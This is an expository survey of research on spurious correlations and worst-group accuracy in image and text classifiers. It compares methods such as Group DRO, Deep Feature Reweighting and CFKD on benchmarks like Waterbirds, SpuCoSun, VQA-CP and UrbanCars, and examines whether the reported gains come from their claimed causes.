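Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes and four groups each. In a revised version of the benchmark, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, added two larger datasets. SpuCoAnimals has eight groups, made up of ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each mostly in its own surroundings. SpuCoSun reverses the roles in Waterbirds by making the background the core feature and a computer-generated object pasted into the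 middle the spurious one. The classes are four kinds of place, and each class's usual kind of object appears in 98.5% of its training images. Most recreational scenes contain a ball, for example, and most residential ones a fruit or vegetable. The four places and four kinds of object form 16 groups.

The researchers tuned every method on validation data with group labels, so their comparison measures only the gain from using the labels for more than tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

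| Method | Further use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 83.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| EIIL | None | 83.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| SPARE | None | 91.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Trains on validation set | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
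| Group balancing | Training set | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Training set | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| PDE | Training set | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 |

To infer the groups, EIIL searches for the division of the training data that most strongly violates IRM's condition, and SPARE clusters the network's outputs early in training. PDE starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds more data.

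Inferring the groups recovers most of the benefit of knowing them. Over the five datasets, ERM averages 56.8%, SPARE 76.5% and group balancing 79.8%. Deep Feature Reweighting averages 79.1%, although it never sees a group label from the training set. Anyone who has labelled a validation set for tuning can therefore gain nearly as much by retraining the last layer on it as by labelling the training set too. (The figures for group balancing may contain an error, because its worst-group and average accuracy are exactly the same on SpuCoAnimals as on SpuCoSun.)

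Just Train Twice and SPARE assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when that feature takes longer to learn. In the easier version of their SpuCoSun dataset, each spurious feature is a single kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the harder version, the ball can also be a basketball or a tennis ball, and the other objects vary similarly. Just Train Twice fell from 63.5% on the easier version to 55.8% on the harder one, and SPARE fell from 66.3% to 62.2%, because both put more minority examples in the wrong group. EIIL gained 1.5 points, and group balancing, which uses the true group labels, rose from 64.4% to 69.9%.

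Joshi and colleagues also conclude that more groups make the problem harder. Averaged over all methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight, and 18 with 16. They acknowledge that a controlled experiment is impossible, since adding groups changes the dataset in other ways. Chance also widens the gap. The SpuCoSun test set has about 250 images per group. If a model's true accuracy were 75% on all 16 groups, its lowest measured group accuracy would still be about 5 points below that on average.

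Scores on SpuCoSun are also low because the pasted object hides part of the scene. With the middle of every image blanked out and no spurious feature present, ERM scored 71.3% on the worst group. The best fix reached 69.9% on the normal images, so it had little left to gain with that network. A vision transformer, which is a stronger type of network, had a much higher limit, and PDE scored 89.2% with it.

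Tuning had large effects throughout. Within the recommended ranges, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the best settings' worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, careful tuning improved on previously published results by 23% on average. Tuning takes about 100 times as much computing time for methods that infer groups, because each attempt requires inferring the groups and then training a new network. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups directly against the labels in the validation set, which saves computing time but still requires those labels.

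### When the validation data are scarce too

If a group is rare in the training data, it will usually be rare in the validation data as well. Delzer and Bender tested this situation at the Technical University of Berlin. Their five collections of images have the following core and spurious features:

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
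| CelebA Smiling | Whether the person smiles | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in the tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature is evenly split in one class and lopsided in the other. Each version has 1,000 images, 200 of them for validation, and each minority group has only two validation images. Follicles has a natural correlation and larger groups, so they left it unchanged.

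The researchers trained a small network with ERM for each of the nine cases, then tried five methods of correcting it. The first column of results in the table below shows average worst-group accuracy over all nine cases, with true group labels for the methods that need them. The other two columns cover the five cases for which the researchers could also infer usable group labels.

| Method | True labels, nine cases | True labels, five cases | Inferred labels, five cases |
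|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 35.8 | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 48.4 | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 47.9 | 52.0 | 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| CFKD | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.1 |

CFKD has the same score in the last two columns because it uses no group labels. Delzer and Bender consider it the most consistently effective method. It was best in six of the nine cases by their main measure, the average of the four groups' accuracies, and in four by worst-group accuracy. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 42.1% for no correction.

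Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and both researchers worked on a 2025 paper about it. The study is therefore not an independent test of CFKD, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The conditions also suited the method in two ways.

In this experiment, CFKD's teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on a version of the dataset with groups of equal size, and it gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. The teacher judged four edits per image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Judging that many edits would be far more work for a human expert than labelling 1,000 backgrounds.

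Deep Feature Reweighting was tested under poor conditions. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same images, so its 32 images for retraining came from the training set, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly already. On Follicles, where it had 372 images for retraining, Deep Feature Reweighting had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods.

To infer group labels, the researchers used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

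1. For each image, calculate how much each part of it, or each internal feature, contributed to the network's answer.
2. Group images with similar patterns of contributions.
3. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide which of them reflect a shortcut.

SpRAy's group labels were almost perfect on Squares. On the symmetric watermark data, it put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. It produced no usable labels for gender in CelebA Blond. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers picked out most clusters by eye. They knew which feature to look for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced their labels.

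The small validation set also made accuracy on small groups unreliable, even when the labels were correct. With two images in a group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that classifies half of such images correctly has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. If a researcher tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly score 100%.

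Results can be erratic. On the symmetric watermark data, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the much less accurate inferred labels. On the same data, RR-ClArC scored 12.6% with inferred labels. But another of its 20 best candidates by validation score had about the same average group accuracy on the test data as the model chosen with true labels. The correction had worked, but selecting on the validation data picked the wrong model. Delzer and Bender think methods with many settings suffer most, because a longer search gives more chances of a lucky score.

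### Who decides what the groups are

Someone has to decide which feature defines the groups and which examples belong in each. For MultiNLI, the official groups depend on whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept this short list to compare their results with earlier ones. A sentence whose only negation is "not" therefore counts as having no negation. If "not" also predicts a contradiction, a model could rely on it, and balancing the official groups would not remove that correlation.

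Broad categories can hide differences in the same way. CivilComments has labels for eight kinds of identity, including "male", "Black" and "Muslim", but the version that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used for training with Group DRO records only whether a comment mentions any of them. After balancing on that label, comments about one religion could still be disproportionately toxic if comments about another were disproportionately non-toxic. In SpuCoAnimals, 472 of the 500 training pictures of small dogs outdoors show them on grass and only three show them on a road. Giving the outdoor group more weight would teach a network little about small dogs on roads.

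The boundary between groups can be arbitrary as well. The watermarks in CelebA Smiling vary continuously in opacity, and Delzer and Bender divided them at 50%, so two nearly identical pictures can fall into different groups. The boundary between classes can also be arbitrary. SpuCoAnimals includes the pug and the affenpinscher among its big dogs, so a network that goes by actual size will misclassify them.

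The clustering in the Berlin study also turned up features that nobody had planned to test. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all such images in the symmetric training data showed healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature, so they could not measure how much the networks relied on them. A network could reach high accuracy on all four official groups of tissue images and still rely on the black bar to predict healthy tissue.

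## Whether the gain comes from the claimed cause

Clinical trials give some patients a placebo because people can improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. A fix can likewise raise a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the mechanism its inventors describe. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested two fixes against the equivalent of a placebo.

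### Sham image cues

The task was visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image, such as "Is this food sweet?" Models can often guess the answer from the wording of the question alone. The VQA-CP benchmark (for "changing priors") exposes this shortcut by re-dividing an older dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

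The two fixes, HINT and SCR, are supposed to make a model base its answers on the right part of the image. People mark which regions matter for a question, and training penalizes the model if other regions influence the answer more. Both fixes raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points, which their inventors attributed to better use of the image.

Shrestha and colleagues retrained each fix with wrong cues. One version treated the regions that people had ignored as the important ones. Two others used random importance scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy on VQA-CP, where the same network without cues scored 40.1%.

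| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The researchers then dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This penalty gave 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

The correct cues slightly improved HINT's use of the image. With them, the correlation between its sensitivity to image regions and people's importance scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10, but for 70% of its correct answers, the most influential region was still not among the three most relevant ones. HINT also raised accuracy a good deal, but accuracy would have risen just as much without the better use of the image.

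A breakdown by type of answer shows where the gain came from:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| SCR, relevant regions | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, random regions | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty on all answers | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Nearly all of the gain is on yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in testing, so anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" helps. Relevant and random cues tied overall, but relevant cues had a small advantage of 2.9 points on the "other" questions. The penalty without cues did almost as well there.

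Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that really used the image would improve on the training data too, but every version lost training accuracy. This argument is less convincing than the evidence from the sham cues, because the shortcut works on the training data and a model that gives it up may well lose some accuracy there. Group DRO had a similar drop in accuracy on Waterbirds.

A sham comparison also reveals little about a treatment that was too weak. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them, which would hide the benefit of looking in the right place. In GQA, another VQA dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but matching them by meaning left only 2.6, so more than half of the supposedly relevant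 objects were irrelevant. Better cues might help more, but that possibility doesn't support the original explanation of the gains from HINT and SCR.

### Reversing the common answers

The same three researchers contributed to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), which shows how easily a method can score well on VQA-CP without answering the questions. For each type of question, the common answers in training are roughly the rare ones in testing. The team built a method that uses this fact and nothing else:

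1. Sort the training questions into 65 types by their first few words.
2. Count how often each answer occurs for each type.
3. Replace each count by its inverse, 1/count.
4. For a test question, pick an answer at random with probability proportional to these inverses.

Suppose 90% of the training answers for one question type are "no", and 90% of the test answers are "yes". The method then answers "yes" 90% of the time and is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the test questions. It uses only the start of each question and ignores the image.

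The table compares it with a standard network and two modifications of that network. One modification always outputs the network's second-highest-scoring answer instead of its highest. The other pairs training questions with random images and lowers the correct answer's score for those pairs, with a weight λ. The last column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training data.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training data |
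|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| First choice forbidden | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

The best published results in the comparison were 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions, and random guessing beat both. It got almost none of the "other" questions right because they have too many possible answers.

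With λ = 12, the random-image penalty reached 55.4% accuracy over all test questions, above the best published 52.0%. But its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the held-out training data, and it was hardly better than the standard network on the "other" test questions. With λ = 5, accuracy on "other" questions rose by 2 points in the test data and fell by about 2 in the held-out data. Teney, Kafle and colleagues think this smaller gain may be a real improvement.

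Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set, and this tuning favours settings that reverse the training answers. They also checked accuracy on familiar data only after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced and there is less to reverse. Measured this way, the penalty with λ = 12 seems to lower accuracy by only 2.7 points.

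### Which part of the error changed

Many methods for domain generalisation aim at a particular part of a network, such as its features or its last layer. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measure whether the intended part improved. They calculate four error rates, using the features that the last layer receives:

1. the model's error on the training domains;
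2. the lowest error that any linear classifier could reach on the test domains with these features;
3. the test-domain error of the one linear classifier that does best on the training and test domains combined;
4. the model's actual error on the test domains.

The first rate measures underfitting of the training set. The increase from the first rate to the second is "test set inseparability", which is large if the features don't separate the classes in new domains. The increase from the second to the third is "training-test misalignment", which means that the features separate the classes in each domain, but no single classifier works in all of them. The increase from the third to the fourth is "classifier non-invariance", which means that a classifier suited to all the domains existed but training did not find it.

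If the four rates were 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%, for example, the components would be 2, 8, 5 and 15 percentage points. A method that improved only the features' separation of the classes would then leave most of the error. The calculation needs labelled data from the test domains, so people can use it to diagnose a method but not to choose one for a domain without labels.

Galstyan and colleagues applied it to Camelyon17 and to a version of Coloured MNIST without flipped labels, in which every domain has its own colours for the digits. They compared seven methods, including ERM.

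| Method | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCORAL, DANN | Features look alike in every domain | Coloured MNIST: alike in the training domains but not in new ones |
| ERM+HSIC | Features hold no information about the domain | Coloured MNIST: success in new domains too, with a strong enough penalty |
| IRM | One classifier is best in every domain | Camelyon17, fixed features: no reduction in classifier non-invariance |
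| Group DRO | Lower error in the worst domain | Camelyon17, fixed features: no reduction in classifier non-invariance |
| Spectral decoupling | Less extreme outputs | Camelyon17, fixed features: lower classifier non-invariance |

On Coloured MNIST, ERM also made the features look alike across the training domains, so finding the same similarity with DeepCORAL and DANN doesn't show that those methods caused it. Most methods separated the classes within each domain but still had errors above 80% in new domains. ERM+HSIC was the exception, with almost no misalignment and a test error of 9%, the same as its training error, when its penalty was near full strength. This is good evidence that the method worked as intended on this dataset, although a still stronger penalty destroyed useful features.

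On Camelyon17, making the features more alike across hospitals did not reduce the error. In models that did well, inseparability was the largest component of the error, and it varied widely between training runs. The researchers therefore took a network already pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only a classifier on top. With these features, ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. IRM's error was 8.1% and Group DRO's was 7.8%. Spectral decoupling reached 7.0%, but so did ERM without its usual penalty on large weights.

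It is hard to tell what caused the drop from 28.7% to 7.7%, because the two networks differed in design and pretraining as well as in whether the features were frozen. At the other unseen hospital, the drop was smaller, from 16.4% to 13.8%. Galstyan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether making domains look alike causes features to deteriorate.

### What ordinary training had already learned

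In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether ERM learns the core feature at all when a shortcut is available. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on the usual images and on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
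|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network fine-tuned without any images of waterbirds on land still correctly classified 94% of the birds in its worst group when the background was removed. It had learned to recognise birds during fine-tuning or kept that ability from pretraining on ImageNet, but the background had outweighed the bird in its predictions.

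The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned Waterbirds' link between bird and background. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual images was 75.2%, about as low as the 73.8% of the network that could have learned the link. Some of the loss in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may therefore come from backgrounds that distract the network for reasons other than a learned link.

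To rule out pretraining as the explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy spurious feature. The bottom half held the core feature, which was one of two digits that are harder to tell apart, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then trained a probe on the network's final features, using a balanced set of images, to see whether it could identify the bottom half.

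For the digits and the clothes, the probe was highly accurate even though the network's own predictions did not depend on the bottom half. For cars and trucks, it succeeded only if the training data contained exceptions to the shortcut, though 1% was enough. So ERM often learns the core feature, but may not when the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. This supports the explanation that the network had already learned useful features but the last layer weighted them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a follow-up in which Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that features from ERM were about as good as those from Group DRO and other specialised methods on several datasets.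 If so, Group DRO's advantage comes mostly from how the last layer weights the features rather than from better features.

But last-layer retraining has limits. Image networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people use shape. On images whose texture and shape indicated different classes, a standard network followed shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without reliable texture raised this to 34%, while training the entire network on such images gave 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

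### Probes of debiased language models

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that models that had stopped using a shortcut usually held more information about it. They worked with BERT, an older language model, mainly on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models tend to answer "follows" when every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the guard" and "The guard thanked the judge".

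All the fixes they tested use a deliberately weak model to learn the shortcut. In debiased focal loss, the loss on each example is

−(1 − p_weak)^γ × log p_main

where p_weak and p_main are the probabilities that the weak and main models assign to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model is 90% sure of the correct answer, and 0.64 if it is 20% sure. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

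Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear probe to predict from the finished model's activations whether a pair had full word overlap. They scored the probe by compression, which compares the fewest bits needed to send someone the correct yes-or-no labels when the receiver can see the activations with a baseline of one bit per label. Compression is 1 if the activations don't help and 4 if they cut the total to a quarter.

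Compression was 1.4 for a model with random weights, 1.9 after pretraining, 3.2 after ordinary training on MultiNLI, and between 3.6 and 4.9 for the debiased models. Accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer also rose with debiasing, from 38.9% to between 53% and 75%. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ increased compression further.

Across three datasets and three kinds of bias, the more successful a fix was, the more information about the bias tended to be extractable from the model. The correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.76 in six of seven cases and was −0.26 in the other, negation words on MultiNLI, but each case had only six to eight models. On another dataset, SNLI, two debiased models improved on the difficult pairs although compression, which measures how extractable the information is, fell for word overlap. A model can therefore improve without holding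 more information about the shortcut. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that every method it compares made the biases easier to extract except its own, DCT, which made them harder to extract.

A model may have to detect word overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that more extractable information is not necessarily bad, and that a finer grasp of negation, for instance, could help a model generalise. But their results count against any claim that these fixes work by removing the biased feature from the network.

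A successful probe shows that information is present in a form that a simple classifier could use, but not that the network uses it. In the experiments with two-part images, the core feature was easy to extract even from networks that ignored it. A failed probe can be more informative. If no linear classifier can detect word overlap in the final features, the last layer can't base its answer on word overlap either, because it is also a linear classifier. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the prediction changes.

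### Editing the suspected feature

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate such a test for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label, and a second part of the data has to confirm the link.
3. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The program checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the label without being told what it should be.
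4. The classifier reads both versions, and the researchers record the change in the probability of the label linked to the pattern.

In one example, the second sentence says that "neither" kind of temple in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows how to build it. The rewritten sentence says the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown", which removes the suspicious words but still contradicts the first sentence. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

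Of the 625 patterns proposed for MultiNLI, ten reached the final stage. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained model of similar design, used six. The table gives five examples with their odds ratios, which compare the odds of the linked label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
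| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

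Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a case where the model did not use a strong correlation in the data. But the estimated effect on BERT is about as large as it is for ordinary negation, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, because its predictions on the fourth pattern hardly changed over 78 pairs, although the correlation was stronger than for any of the first three.

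The method also passed a check on film reviews. Words such as "terrible" predict the verdict, but replacing them with other negative wording should not change the prediction of a model that uses the review's meaning. None of the 13 patterns tested on two review datasets had a significant effect.

When an example contains several patterns, the language model's edit removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and, judging strictly, found five that no longer clearly had their original label. If one edit in ten changed the correct label, even a perfect model's average could fall by up to 10 points, which is as large as several of the effects in the table. Changed labels can't fully explain the effects, though, because removing three of the patterns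 did not affect RoBERTa, which was tested on the same edited pairs.

An effect also doesn't show that using the feature is a mistake. In online comments, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the verified patterns to form groups for DFR and then repeated the test. On BERT, DFR reduced the average effect of the edits by 62%, but worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Retraining the whole network on the same groups also reduced the effect by 62%, but raised worst-group accuracy to 68.6%. Worst-group accuracy can therefore fall or rise when a model relies less on the known shortcuts. Part of the 62% could also come from the model becoming less confident overall, since a less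 confident model would react less to any edit.

### Evidence for a causal claim

The most direct test is a sham version of the fix, which is often easy to run. For Group DRO, one could shuffle the background annotations among the pictures of each class. The classes and group sizes would stay the same, but the annotations would no longer identify the backgrounds. If most of the gain remained, knowledge of the backgrounds could not be responsible for it. LaBonte and colleagues similarly found that last-layer retraining kept most of its benefit when they balanced only the classes.

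Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend showing that the benefit grows with the strength of the fix. This is useful but not sufficient. In their own experiments, test accuracy rose with the strength of the fix (λ) even though the method was mostly learning to reverse the training answers. The problem became visible when they measured the same model's accuracy on held-out training data, without retraining it.

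Researchers can test whether a fix reduced reliance on a spurious feature by editing that feature and comparing the effect before and after the fix. They need a control, such as edits of similar size that leave the feature in place, because the effect could also shrink if the model became less confident. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe similar difficulties with changes to a network's internal activations. One change may affect several behaviours, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or have the same effect as a change to a quite different feature. They argue that a claim about a mechanism should be falsifiable and replicable, and should predict something new.

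The explanation offered for HINT and SCR is that they teach models to look at the right part of the image. If so, they should make models better at counting objects, which is hard to do without looking. Accuracy on number questions was 12.0% without either method, 13.8% with HINT and 11.5% with SCR.

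## Whether a model drops one shortcut and takes up another

Waterbirds has one planted cue, the background, so the usual test on it would not reveal whether a fix made a network switch from the background to something else. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced two benchmarks with several cues to look for such a switch.

### Two cues in UrbanCars

Each picture in UrbanCars shows a car in front of a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The backgrounds are also urban (alleys, crosswalks) or country (forest roads, field roads), and so are the objects (fire hydrants and stop signs, or cows and horses). In training, the background matches the car in 95% of pictures. So does the object, independently of the background. *GRIT* (2025) gives the resulting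 number of training pictures for each kind of car:

| | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 3,610 | 190 |
| Unusual background | 190 | 10 |

All the combinations are equally common in the test set. Li and colleagues start from in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data, and measure how far accuracy falls below it in three cases. The background gap is the drop when only the background is unusual, the object gap is the drop when only the object is unusual, and the combined gap is the drop when both are. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the pictures in which both cues are unusual, so it could not show which cue a network relies on.

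| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
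| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for only one cue, Group DRO nearly closed that cue's gap but more than doubled the other. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, narrowed the object gap but tripled the background gap. Spectral decoupling, which discourages extreme outputs, avoided this trade-off: it cut the object gap to 3.6 and the combined gap to 36.1, and left the background gap almost unchanged at 15.0.

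The two rows for Just Train Twice differ only in how long the first network trained, yet they have opposite results. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which ERM learns the cues. After one pass through the data, ERM's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. The errors at that point are therefore mostly exceptions to the background rule, and the second network trains heavily on them. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, so the errors include more exceptions to the object rule.

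### Why the other gap can widen

Suppose a researcher balances the backgrounds but does nothing about the objects. The background no longer helps to predict the label, but the object still matches the car in 95% of the training pictures, so a network that switches to the object is right on nearly all of them. A network that used the car itself would always be right, but the car's shape may be harder to learn, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour features that are easy to extract. Training clearly favours the car only if pictures with a mismatched background and pictures with a mismatched object both carry enough weight.

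Networks also seem to rely less on one shortcut when another is available. *MiMu* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. Those trained with both relied less on the background than those trained with only the misleading background.

However, the object gap can widen even if the network relies on the object no more than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a simple linear model, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the correct answer. For example, let the car count for 4, the background for 6 and the object for 5:

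| Picture | Before the fix | Background removed from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background is unusual | 4 − 6 + 5 = 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Only the object is unusual | 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Both are unusual | 4 − 6 − 5 = −7 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

A positive total gives the right answer. The object counts for 5 throughout, but pictures with an unusual object now get the wrong answer, because the background had previously outweighed the object. The lowest total rises from −7 to −1. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for a particular group.

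The results for group subsampling on UrbanCars suggest that both explanations are partly right. The published gaps are enough to work out the accuracy in each group:

| Training | Both usual | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Subsampling with background labels | 94.5 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Subsampling with object labels | 96.3 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |

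With background labels, accuracy fell by 30 points on pictures where only the object was unusual and rose by 28 on pictures where both the object and the background were. Averaged over the two kinds of background, an unusual object lowered accuracy by 33 points under ERM and by 38 after the fix. So the network relied on the object about as much as before, and the fix mainly changed which pictures it misclassified. The tripling of the object gap, taken alone, overstates how much this reliance grew.

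When subsampling used object labels, the average accuracy drop from an unusual background rose from 37 points to 64, which suggests that the network relied more on the background. Part of the increase may have come from the network learning less about cars, since subsampling keeps only 800 of the 8,000 training pictures. CutMix's result is also hard to explain by lost support alone, because removing only the object's influence should have narrowed the combined gap, but the gap grew from 69.2 to 86.5 points.

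Alavi also tested the theory on photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the validation pictures of cartons has one. To make ImageNet-W, they put a transparent Chinese watermark across the middle of every validation picture.

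Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. All the models tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average. But ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, a difference called the carton gap. This is good evidence that the network associates the watermark with cartons.

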